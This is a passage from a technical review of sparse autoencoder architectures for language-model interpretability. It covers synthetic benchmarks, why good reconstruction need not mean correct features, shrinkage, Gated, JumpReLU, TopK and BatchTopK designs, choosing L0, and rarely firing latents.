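| Standard L1 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

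Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction and the worst firing F1. Matryoshka had nearly the worst reconstruction but scored highest on both directions and firing. The standard deviation between training runs was below 0.005 for every score in the table, so these gaps are not noise.

The vectors contained enough information for much better detection. Logistic regression classifiers trained on the true labels for the 4,096 most frequent features reached a mean F1 of 0.974.

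F1 also depends heavily on how many latents fire. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on the same data, with seven values of L0 for each of the five types. F1 fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45 for every type except Matryoshka, which peaked at around 25 to 30. MCC held steady or rose slightly. A latent that fires too often loses precision but can still have the right decoder direction. This matters when choosing L0, because the 4,096 most frequent features have a true L0 of about 25, yet JumpReLU and BatchTopK had a higher F1 at 20 than at 25.

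### Why good reconstruction did not mean correct features

An average sample has 34 active features, about 25 of which are among the 4,096 most frequent. An autoencoder that learned exactly those 4,096 features would therefore explain roughly three quarters of the variance. Matching pursuit explained 84%, so part of its reconstruction must have come from something other than those features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso traced this to overlap between directions. They varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, between 256 and 1,536. The same features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. With more overlap, the other autoencoders reconstructed the vectors less well. Matching pursuit reconstructed them better, but its MCC and F1 fell. It selects latents step by step and can find a combination that adds up to nearly the right vector, even if the features behind those latents are absent.

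Missing features cause a different error. Suppose a parent has a latent but its four children do not, and each child fires on a fifth of the parent's samples. Adding a fifth of each child's direction to the parent latent's decoder direction can lower the squared error. If the five directions are perpendicular and the mean strengths are equal, the best decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 1/√1.16 ≈ 0.93 with the parent's true direction, even if the latent fires on exactly the right samples at the right strengths.

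*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026) indicates the size of this effect. A decoder with 4,096 latents, trained on the true feature activations, reached an MCC of only about 0.87, so the Matryoshka score of 0.79 is closer to the practical limit than it looks. The post also describes an autoencoder that an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, developed on the benchmark over a couple of days with occasional human guidance. Its F1 was 0.97, level with the logistic regression classifiers, and its MCC was 0.84. According to the post, however, the design was probably partly over-tuned to this one data set, and early trials on language models were inconclusive.

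The distribution of firing frequencies can also make reconstruction a misleading measure of feature recovery. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) simulated 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave the autoencoders 3,200 latents, enough to represent every feature. Strengths were log-normal and L0 was 20. In one version, frequencies were log-uniform between about 0.000003 and 0.063. All the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every sample, recovered 43%.

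The firing frequencies largely explain this result. Under that log-uniform distribution, the most frequent 9% of features produce about 59% of all firings. They also produce about 59% of the variance, because every feature has the same distribution of strengths. An autoencoder could therefore achieve most of the 71% without learning any of the other 91% of features.

This explanation does not work for the other version, in which every feature fired on 0.625% of samples. JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka still explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TopK found 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit on the number of active latents in each sample allows fewer alternative solutions.

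Their task was also harder than SynthSAEBench. In 100 dimensions, random directions have a typical cosine similarity of 0.1, so 19 other active features create interference of about 0.46 against a typical strength of 1. The ratio of signal to interference is about 2, compared with about 5 in SynthSAEBench. Their features were also independent, whereas SynthSAEBench contains the kind of hierarchy that Matryoshka autoencoders are meant to capture, which may partly explain why Matryoshka ranks first in the table.

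*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why low error does not determine the features. If features fire so rarely that they almost never coincide, the training loss is approximately a sum with one term per feature. Each term is the squared error when that feature is active alone, weighted by how often this happens and by the feature's mean squared strength. The weight is then close to p(μ² + σ²), the same quantity that gave unit A a much larger role in reconstruction than unit B. The loss is zero whenever each feature's vector is reconstructed correctly, whether by one latent or by several together.

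The approximation holds only if no feature fires on more than 1/n of samples, where n is the number of features. Even the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench fires about eight times that often, so the theorem does not directly explain the benchmark's results.

### Other distributions of firing strength

SynthSAEBench features nearly always fire at close to their mean strength. Other simulations include many more weak firings. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) multiplies an on-off variable by a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as Elhage and colleagues did in their 2022 toy models of superposition. Another option is a shifted exponential, which has a minimum strength and a long upper tail. All of these are spike-and-slab models with a spike at zero, and they differ in how strength is distributed when a feature fires.

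To compare them, give each a mean strength of 5 and ask how many firings are weaker than 2, or about twice the interference in SynthSAEBench:

| Distribution of strengths with mean 5 | σ/μ | Share of firings below 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.10 | practically none |
| Log-normal, standard deviation 0.25 on the log scale | 0.25 | 0.02% |
| Gamma, shape 4 | 0.50 | 8% |
| Exponential shifted to start at 2.5 | 0.50 | none |
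| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 0.58 | 20% |

The gamma and the shifted exponential have the same mean and standard deviation, but a detector that needs a strength of at least 2 would miss one firing in twelve under the gamma and none under the shifted exponential. So p, μ and σ do not determine how easy a feature is to detect. Reporting a low percentile of the feature's firing strengths as well could help.

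Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave all features the same standard deviation in firing strength and raised it from 0.5 to 10. A moderate increase improved MCC and lowered F1 for every autoencoder. They suggest that very strong firings make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to tell from interference. When the spread was high, the standard L1 autoencoder had the best MCC, and they could not explain why.

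At the upper end of that test, the larger spread also makes the features fire a third less often and about twice as strongly. With a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, the Gaussian is negative a third of the time, and the ReLU turns those values into zeros. By the formulas for a Gaussian cut off at zero, the remaining firings have a mean of about 9.9 and a standard deviation of about 6.9. The benchmark defines firing by the on-off variable alone, so it still counts the zeros as firings, although no autoencoder could detect them. This probably explains some of the fall in F1.

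Changing the assumptions can also change which evaluation methods look trustworthy. Spurious Correlation Removal, a benchmark for autoencoders trained on language models, tests whether deleting a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute, such as gender when the task is to identify someone's profession. Chanin built an equivalent for simulated data and compared its scores with MCC. Among trained autoencoders, the rank correlation between the two was 0.65 on the standard data, 0.90 when strengths had 2.5 times the standard deviation, 0.30 when features fired half as often, and −0.10 when they fired 1.5 times as often. These figures are rough because each altered data set had only five trained autoencoders, but they show that a method that works under one set of frequencies needs testing under others.

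### A Poisson-gamma model with one rate for both parts

The models so far let a researcher set frequency and strength separately. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) starts instead from a topic model, which describes each document as a mixture of topics, and treats an autoencoder's latents as those topics. A document's vector is a sum of contributions, and the number of contributions has a Poisson distribution with mean ρ. Each contribution belongs to topic k with probability θₖ and has a gamma-distributed strength with shape α₀ and rate β.

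For a given document, the number of contributions to topic k is Poisson with mean r = ρθₖ. The topic is inactive only if that number is zero, which has probability e^(−r), so

p = 1 − e^(−r)

A single contribution has mean strength m = α₀/β, so the topic's total strength, including the zeros, has mean rm. Dividing by p gives the mean when active:

μ = rm / (1 − e^(−r))

The variance of the total is r times the mean square of one contribution, or rm²(1 + 1/α₀). Adding the squared mean, dividing by p and comparing with μ² gives

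σ²/μ² = p[1 + (1 + 1/α₀)/r] − 1

Both p and μ rise with r, so the single rate r controls how often the topic is active and how strong it is. With m = 5 and α₀ = 4, the formulas give:

| Rate r | Firing frequency p | Mean strength μ | σ/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 5.03 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 5.25 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 63% | 7.9 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 95% | 15.8 | 0.59 |

For rare features, how often a feature fires is only weakly linked to how strongly it fires. Raising r from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the feature fire more than nine times as often but less than 5% more strongly, because when a rare topic is active, it nearly always has just one contribution. At frequencies typical of latents, the model therefore behaves almost like a two-part model with gamma strengths. The frequency would give much information about the strength only for topics active in a large share of documents.

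Girrbach and Akata derive the L1 autoencoder from this model by letting the number of contributions grow without limit while each one shrinks. The probability of no contributions, e^(−r), then goes to zero, and a topic's total strength becomes an ordinary gamma variable, which may be tiny but is never exactly zero. The zeros come from estimation. With suitable settings, finding the single most probable set of activations is the same as minimising squared error plus an L1 penalty, and that penalty sets many activations to exactly zero, so a latent can often be zero even if the underlying quantity never is.

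### Evidence from real models

Deng and colleagues tested the assumption behind all these simulations, that a model's activations are sums of a few directions. They fitted sparse sums to the activations and computed a normalised loss, which is roughly the total strength per sample divided by the typical maximum strength, plus a penalty for reconstruction error. Simulated sparse data had a clearly lower loss than three controls: Gaussian noise, noise with occasional extremely long vectors, and vectors whose entries were randomly +1 or −1. The token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) of BERT, GPT-2 and other small models also had a much lower loss than Gaussian noise. Every layer of four BERT models appeared sparse, especially the first and last.

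That is reasonable evidence for sparse sums in small, older models, but it hardly constrains the distribution of strengths. In the simulated data, 20 active features with uniform strengths should give a score of 10, the same as 10 features that always fire at full strength. Like the Treves–Rolls index, the score has the weakness of combining the number of active features with their strengths.

Long-tailed firing frequencies have better support. Korznikov and colleagues chose a log-uniform distribution, citing the long tail measured in real latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite the power laws found in natural data, above all in word frequencies. Neither argument establishes a particular curve. Words are not features, and the classic exponent for word frequencies is close to 1, not 0.5. Latent frequencies depend partly on the autoencoder, which may split a common feature into several latents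 or miss a rare one. The two simulations also differ greatly in their tails. The rarest features fire on one sample in 2,000 in SynthSAEBench and on about one in 300,000 in the simulation by Korznikov and colleagues. Over 200 million training samples, they would fire 100,000 times in SynthSAEBench and about 630 times in the other simulation.

The choice of strength distribution has the least evidence behind it. The rectified Gaussian comes from the older Bernoulli-Gaussian tradition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the length of their vectors, 28 on average with a standard deviation of 5, to a layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. But for nearly perpendicular features, the average length depends mainly on L0 times the mean squared strength, so 340 active features with strengths near 1.5 would match it as well as 34 with strengths near 4.8. The uniform, log-normal and gamma choices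 are not based on fits to measured strengths either, and the right family remains an open question.

A fairer test of how feature strengths are distributed would simulate features under each candidate distribution, train the same type of autoencoder on each data set, and compare the resulting latent strengths with those from a language model. Fitting a curve to the strengths of real latents would not be enough. In SynthSAEBench, interference would make a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5 appear to have one of about 1.1 in a simple dot product. A JumpReLU or BatchTopK autoencoder would also remove the weakest firings, which best distinguish a gamma from a shifted exponential.

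## Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders: deciding whether to fire separately from how strongly

In SynthSAEBench, a feature's frequency and strength have separate parameters, but a standard autoencoder controls both with one L1 penalty. The penalty is meant to make latents fire less often, and it does this by lowering every activation, including those that should be high. Several newer designs control frequency and strength separately, and each changes what these two quantities mean for a latent.

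### Shrinkage

Suppose a feature is present on a token with strength x, and one latent has exactly the right decoder direction, of length 1. If the latent's activation is a, the loss on that token is

(x − a)² + λa

The slope of this loss with respect to a is −2(x − a) + λ, which is zero at a = x − λ/2. Activations cannot be negative, so the loss is smallest at a = 0 whenever x is below λ/2. With λ = 2, a true strength of 5 becomes 4, 1.5 becomes 0.5, and 0.8 becomes zero. Researchers call this systematic underestimation shrinkage.

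Shrinkage distorts weak firings most, relative to their size. It also changes σ/μ, which rescaling a latent would not. If shrinkage lowers every firing by 1, a feature with a mean strength of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 produces a latent with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so σ/μ rises from 0.20 to 0.25.

An L0 penalty avoids the problem by adding a fixed λ to the loss for each active latent, however strongly it fires. The loss is then λ if the latent fires at its true strength x and x² if it stays at zero, so it should fire whenever x is above √λ. With λ = 1 the cutoff is 1, the same as for the L1 penalty with λ = 2, but 5 stays 5 and 1.5 stays 1.5. However, the L0 penalty is hard to train with, because training follows the slope of the loss downhill and the number of active latents changes in jumps, which gives it no useful slope.

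Besides the penalty, the encoder bias can cause underestimation. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that a latent's pre-activation is often slightly above zero on tokens that lack the feature. If it goes as high as 1 on those tokens, lowering the encoder bias by 1 removes the false firings but also reduces a strength of 5 to 4. Because a ReLU's cutoff is fixed at zero, lowering the bias to make a latent fire less often also makes it fire less strongly.

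*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) measured shrinkage in trained autoencoders by freezing the decoder and the set of active latents on each token, then adjusting only the nonzero activations to minimise squared error. The adjustment raised activations on average in ReLU autoencoders, but was smaller and had no consistent direction in TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty. The adjustment closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two designs, so shrinkage cannot be the only disadvantage of the L1 penalty.

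### The Gated SAE

The Gated SAE has one path for whether a latent fires and another for how strongly. It comes from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind. Write v for the vector of model activations. The two paths compute

π = W_gate(v − b_dec) + b_gate

h = ReLU(W_mag(v − b_dec) + b_mag)

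and a latent's activation is its entry in h if its entry in π is above zero, and zero otherwise. The first line is the gating path and the second the magnitude path.

Two full sets of encoder weights would make the autoencoder 50% larger, so the two paths share most of their weights. Each latent's weights in W_mag are its weights in W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number, e^r. For each latent, both paths therefore project the input onto the same direction and differ only in scale and bias, which adds two parameters per latent.

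The training loss has three terms:

‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(πᵢ) + ‖v − v̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error, computed from the gated activations. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive gate pre-activations. A penalty on the gate's on/off output would provide no useful gradient, the same problem an L0 penalty has. The third term, the auxiliary loss, measures the error when the decoder reconstructs v from the gate pre-activations alone. It keeps the gate tied to the presence of features, since the penalty by itself would push every gate shut. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the gate without changing the decoder directions.

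In the one-feature example, let both paths measure the true strength x, with λ = 2. The penalty and the auxiliary loss together are (x − π)² + 2π when π is positive, so the gate settles at π = x − 1. The magnitude path is not penalized and settles at h = x. A strength of 5 gives a gate value of 4 and an output of 5, and a strength of 0.8 gives a gate value of −0.2 and an output of zero. The penalty still shrinks the gate value, but only the sign of that value affects the output.

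A Gated SAE resembles Cragg's two-part model, with separate parameters for whether and how much. The shared weights bring it closer to Tobin's, because a single measurement of the input determines both. Let u be that measurement for one latent. The latent fires when u exceeds −b_gate, and at that point the magnitude path outputs

θ = b_mag − e^r b_gate

If θ is positive, the activation jumps from zero to θ and rises from there. In the example, θ is 1, so every nonzero activation is at least 1.

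Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained a version with completely separate weights for the two paths, and it did slightly worse. A second direction for strength therefore seems unnecessary, at least for reconstruction. Removing the scale e^r made results slightly worse, as did letting the auxiliary loss update the decoder.

"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" compared Gated and standard autoencoders on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Gated training steps need up to 50% more computation, so the standard autoencoders were given 50% more latents. Gated SAEs still reconstructed better at every L0 tested, and at many sites they needed about half as many active latents for the same effect on the language model's predictions. Gated reconstructions had the right length on average, whereas standard ones were too short, and increasingly so as λ rose.

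To test how much of the Gated autoencoder's improvement came from correcting the strengths, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a standard autoencoder and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent's strength. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement, which suggests that the L1 penalty had also made the standard autoencoder learn worse directions. Human raters who did not know which design a latent came from scored Gated latents 0.13 higher than standard ones for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 2. The 90% interval ran from 0 to 0.26, so the difference is too uncertain to conclude that Gated latents are more interpretable.

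### JumpReLU and its learned threshold

JumpReLU produces the same kind of activation more simply. Each latent has one pre-activation z and its own learned threshold θ. Its activation is the full value of z if z is above θ and zero otherwise. The loss is squared error plus λ times the number of active latents.

This brings back the problem that a count has no slope. If a threshold moves by a tiny amount, the loss on nearly every token stays exactly the same, and on a few tokens it jumps. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the average loss over all possible inputs does change smoothly, and they derived its slope:

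(E[2θ d·(v − v̂) | z = θ] − λ) · g(θ)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction and g is the probability density of its pre-activation. The first term in brackets is the increase in reconstruction error when the latent stops firing on tokens at the threshold, and λ is the penalty removed. The density weights their difference by how many tokens lie at the threshold. In the one-feature example, dropping a firing of strength θ adds θ² to the squared error and removes a penalty of λ, so the threshold settles at √λ, as in the direct calculation.

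Training estimates this slope from a batch of tokens with a straight-through estimator, which computes activations with the true step function but substitutes a made-up slope when adjusting the weights. In the simplest version, the substitute slope of the step with respect to θ is −1/ε for pre-activations inside a window of width ε around the threshold and zero elsewhere. Averaging over a batch amounts to taking the fraction of tokens in the window and dividing by its width, a standard density estimate. A narrower window reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier, and the noise can be severe for a rare latent. If z is standard normal and θ is 3, a window of width 0.1 catches fewer than two tokens on average in a batch of 4,096.

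The L0 penalty has a gradient only with respect to the thresholds. The other weights are trained on reconstruction error alone, so the penalty does not shrink activation strengths.

In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At a given L0, JumpReLU reconstructed better than Gated and at least as well as TopK. Five raters judged latents from 81 of these autoencoders and found the three designs about equally interpretable. Dense latents were more common in JumpReLU and TopK than in Gated.

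### How the threshold sets the frequency

For a JumpReLU latent the firing frequency is the probability that z exceeds θ, which is the area under the density g to the right of θ. Raising the threshold slightly removes a thin slice of that area, so

dp/dθ = −g(θ)

As the threshold θ rises, the firing frequency falls at a rate equal to the pre-activation density at the threshold, g(θ). This is the simplest case of a theorem in *Jumping Ahead*, which gives the corresponding slope for the average of any quantity over the tokens above a cutoff. Applying the theorem to z gives a rate of θg(θ) for the fall in overall mean activation, because each lost firing had strength θ. The mean strength of the remaining firings rises because the lost firings are the weakest.

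Two latents can fire at nearly the same frequency but have very different pre-activation densities at the threshold. With θ = 3, a latent with a standard normal pre-activation fires on 0.135% of tokens. Raising the threshold to 3.1 reduces that to 0.097%, a drop of more than a quarter. The two-cluster pre-activation from the first section, with 99.9% of tokens around −3 and 0.1% around 10, fires on 0.1% of tokens at θ = 3. Because this threshold lies in the gap between the clusters, raising it to 3.1 would remove only about five of the 100,000 firings per 100 million tokens.

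The first latent's frequency depends heavily on λ, which a researcher chose, while the second's depends almost entirely on its input. Reporting g(θ)/p, the proportional fall in frequency per unit rise in the threshold, would distinguish the two cases. This ratio is about 3.3 for the first latent and 0.0004 for the second.

A threshold above zero also breaks the link between firing frequency and σ/μ that holds for a ReLU with a normal pre-activation. The table compares two ways of cutting off the same standard normal variable. The ReLU latent uses its bias to subtract the cutoff from every firing, while the JumpReLU latent keeps the full value.

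| Cutoff | Firing frequency | ReLU mean strength | ReLU σ/μ | JumpReLU mean strength | JumpReLU σ/μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.53 | 0.85 | 1.53 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.37 | 0.91 | 2.37 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.28 | 0.94 | 3.28 | 0.08 |

Both latents fire on the same tokens, with the same standard deviation in strength. A low σ/μ at a low frequency rules out a single normal pre-activation for a ReLU latent, but not for a JumpReLU latent, because the threshold alone can produce that ratio. To tell whether a JumpReLU latent responds to a distinct feature, an analyst should look at its pre-activations on both sides of the threshold.

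### TopK and BatchTopK: frequency as the result of a competition

TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on squared error alone, with no sparsity penalty. Choosing k fixes L0 in advance, whereas the L1, Gated and standard JumpReLU designs need several training runs to find the λ that gives a desired L0. Gao and colleagues used TopK to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

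They also built explanations of latents from short token patterns and tested them on new text. At a similar L0, the explanations covered over 1.5 times as large a share of firings for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. Fewer stray weak firings among TopK latents would explain both results.

Gao and colleagues note that, without an encoder bias, TopK is equivalent to a JumpReLU whose threshold varies by token so that exactly k latents are active. In their analysis of inactive latents, Simon and colleagues likewise describe the boundary as zero for a ReLU and input-dependent for TopK. In TopK, a latent fires when its pre-activation exceeds the k-th largest among all the other latents. For example, with k = 2, a latent with a pre-activation of 2 is inactive if the two highest others are 5 and 3, but fires if they are 1.5 and 1.

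The firing frequency of a TopK latent therefore depends on its competitors as well as on the latent itself. Retraining the autoencoder with more latents can lower that frequency even if the latent's own weights stay the same. The frequencies of all the latents must also add up to k on any set of texts. If some latents fire more on source code than on poetry, others must fire less, even if the features they represent are no rarer in source code. L0 carries no information because it is always k.

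Gao and colleagues thought that fixing the number of active latents per token was probably suboptimal, and BatchTopK relaxes this constraint. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) keep the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens. With 4,096 tokens and k = 32, that is 131,072 activations, and some tokens can have more of them than others. In one of their autoencoders, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were beginning-of-text markers, which carry little information.

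At an L0 of 32, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK also had lower squared error than JumpReLU on both models, but JumpReLU usually degraded Gemma's predictions less.

During training, whether a BatchTopK latent fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence after training by averaging the smallest surviving activation from each of many batches and using that average as a single threshold for all latents. The resulting autoencoder is a JumpReLU with a shared threshold, so the density result applies to it, and changing the threshold most affects latents with many pre-activations near the threshold.

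A latent's frequency under the shared threshold can differ from its frequency under the batch rule. To get repeatable counts of how often pairs of latents fire together, *MetaSAEs* (2026) gave each latent its own threshold, calibrated on 5 million tokens to match its frequency under the batch rule as closely as possible. This preserves p for each latent, but may not preserve which tokens the latent fires on. Papers that report a firing frequency for a BatchTopK latent should state which of the three rules produced it.

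### When L0 is wrong

In all these designs, the researcher chooses L0, or a λ that determines it. Researchers usually treat this choice as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, which improves with more active latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that some values of L0 are incorrect, because the wrong number of active latents changes which directions the autoencoder learns.

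Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest example has five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each fires on 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 tends to fire together with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They then started another autoencoder from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a component of feature 0's direction, but none of one another's. When they made feature 0 tend not to fire with the other features, the latents acquired a negative component of its direction instead.

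An extreme case shows why. Suppose feature 0 has strength 1 when active, but its latent never fires. The decoder's constant vector and feature 1's latent can still reproduce part of feature 0. If feature 0 is active on 60% of samples with feature 1 and 27% of those without, squared error is lowest when the constant contains 0.27 times feature 0's direction and feature 1's latent adds another 0.33. If the two rates are 20% and 53%, the constant should contain 0.53 and the latent should subtract 0.33. If the features are independent, the latent should add none of feature 0's direction. At an L0 of 1.8, feature 0's latent is missing only some of the time, so the mixing is weaker, but its sign still follows the correlation.

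The mixing distorts a latent's activation statistics as well as its direction. Suppose the encoder of the latent with the extra 0.33 measures the input along the same mixed direction, scaled to length 1. Feature 1 always has strength 1, but the latent's pre-activation is 0.95 when feature 1 is alone and 1.26 when feature 0 is also present. Feature 0 alone gives 0.32, so the latent fires falsely if its threshold is below that value. As a result, feature 1 appears to vary in strength, and its apparent frequency may be too high.

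Negative correlations could make this a widespread problem in language, where most topics exclude most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that includes a meaningless negative component for Harry Potter.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built a larger example, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many remained correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. This mixed autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one with the 50 correct directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. A plot of reconstruction against L0, the standard way to compare designs, would therefore show the correct autoencoder as worse. They also prove that when L0 is below the true value, the correct solution is not a local minimum of the error, so training will not settle on it from any starting point.

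Starting training with L0 too high did less lasting harm than starting with it too low. An autoencoder that began at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the right features, while one that began at 2 and went up to 11 still had many wrong features at the end.

Nobody knows the true L0 for language models, so the evidence is indirect. Decoder directions that mix features overlap more with each other and with inputs that should be unrelated to them. In the 50-feature example, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions was lowest at the true L0. For Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a related measure based on projections of the model's activations onto the decoder directions. This measure rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that read only a few latents also did best at an L0 of around 200, on a benchmark of more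 than 100 tasks. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

Two different measures gave roughly the same L0, which is good evidence that very low values do harm but weaker evidence that there is one correct value. In a different layer of Gemma-2-2b, an L0 of 750 seemed to make some latents purer and others more mixed, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that each latent has its own best threshold. That may be why JumpReLU, which can set a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK on the classification tasks at high L0.

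In SynthSAEBench, JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders detected features better at an L0 below the true one, but the directions they learned were no better there. The best L0 for learning a feature's direction may therefore be higher than the best L0 for detecting the feature. With either type of autoencoder, a researcher could train at the higher L0 and then raise the thresholds before measuring how often features fire.

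### Signed firing and probabilistic gates

The latents described so far are either zero or positive. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) lets a latent fire in both directions, so that one latent could cover both "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". The latent adds its decoder direction to the reconstruction when the gate's input is above an upper threshold, subtracts it when the input is below a lower threshold, and is zero in between. As in the original Gated SAE, a penalty and an auxiliary loss train the gate, and the penalty does not shrink the activation strengths.

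Describing such a latent requires two frequencies and two distributions of strength, one of each for positive firings and one of each for negative firings. Its overall mean is p₊μ₊ − p₋μ₋, where μ₋ is the mean magnitude of the negative firings. A latent that fires at +4 on 1% of tokens and at −4 on another 1% has a mean of zero, the same as a latent that never fires.

Wieciech and colleagues compared signed autoencoders with 16,384 latents and ordinary Gated ones with 32,768 at three sites each in Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At an L0 of 64, the difference in the share of variance explained ranged from −0.008 to +0.022. The signed version's share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower across the six sites. Part of that gap comes from the difference in size. Compared with Gated autoencoders of the same size, the signed version had fewer dead latents at five sites and more at the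 sixth.

The added capacity did little to make the latents more meaningful. Depending on the site, between 8% and 77% of latents in the smaller signed autoencoders fired often enough in both directions to measure each side, but judges in a blinded audit could rarely name any opposition between the two sides. When Wieciech and colleagues intervened on signed latents, the two sides had opposite effects on the model's behaviour, even when no reader could say what the opposition was. For description, it is safer to treat the two sides as separate latents that share a direction, and never to add their frequencies.

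Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic TopK Sparse Autoencoder for Interpreting the Activations of Large Language Models*, make the gate random. Their gates follow a Binary Concrete distribution, a smooth approximation of a coin flip. To sample a gate value, one adds random noise to a score, divides by a temperature and squashes the result to between 0 and 1. At a low temperature nearly every sample is close to 0 or 1, but it still changes smoothly with the score, so the gate can be trained by gradient descent. The randomness also lets latents that would otherwise never be selected fire occasionally and be trained.

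The method outperformed the baselines on GPT-2 and Qwen3 when few latents were active, and it kept more latents alive. Li and colleagues also report that a latent's activation strength correlates better with confidence that the feature is present.

A random gate gives every token a firing probability, and the firing frequency p becomes the average of these probabilities. A frequency of 1% could then mean that the latent always fires on 1% of tokens or that it fires half the time on 2% of them, so the spread of the probabilities is worth reporting too. If strength partly reflects confidence, a weak firing may mean that the feature is faint or that its presence is doubtful. The two-part model assumes that whether a latent fires is separate from how strongly it fires, but here strength again carries some information about whether it fires. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) removes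 strength altogether, which avoids the ambiguity but increases reconstruction error.

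## Latents that never or almost never fire

Choosing L0 fixes the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, but the individual frequencies usually vary widely. Within one autoencoder, some latents may fire on one token in a hundred, others on one in ten million, and others never.

### The histogram of log firing frequency

Researchers usually show the spread of firing frequencies with a histogram of the base-10 logarithms. A latent's firing frequency is the number of tokens on which it fires divided by the total number of tokens. The logarithm separates rare latents that a linear scale would group together. With linear bins 0.001 wide, for example, frequencies of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷ would both fall in the first bin, although one is a thousand times the other. A latent that never fires has a frequency of zero, which has no logarithm, so it needs a separate bar.

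Bricken and colleagues used these histograms in 2023 as a quick check on training. Many of the histograms had two humps, which in one autoencoder lay near 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. Their informal impression was that nearly all the latents in the higher-frequency hump were interpretable and almost none in the lower-frequency hump were. They named the lower-frequency hump the ultralow density cluster, using "density" to mean firing frequency. In the autoencoder they studied most closely, 168 of the 4,096 latents never fired on 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million tokens and had other unusual properties. They excluded both groups, 11% of the total, from their analysis.

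To identify the cluster, Bricken and colleagues looked at each latent's encoder bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors, as well as how often it fired. Frequency alone was not enough because the two humps overlapped in large autoencoders with a strong L1 penalty, and larger autoencoders kept learning rarer features that seemed real. A latent that detects one direction and adds an unrelated one to the reconstruction is probably not representing anything.

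### Thousands of latents with one encoder direction

Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* showed that a count of rare latents can be misleading. Nanda trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the 2,048 MLP neurons of another one-layer model. None of the latents was dead, but about 60% had a firing frequency below 0.0001 and formed a separate hump in the frequency distribution.

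The encoder vectors of almost all these rare latents pointed in nearly the same direction. Of the latents in the hump, 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average encoder vector. A second autoencoder, trained from a different random starting point, had a rare group with nearly the same average direction (cosine similarity 0.96). The decoder vectors did not share a common direction.

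About 9,800 latents were in the hump. Each had a frequency below 0.0001, so together they add less than 1 to the average L0, the number of active latents per token. If they fired independently, more than five would rarely be active at once. But Nanda found an input on which 95% of them, over 9,000, fired together.

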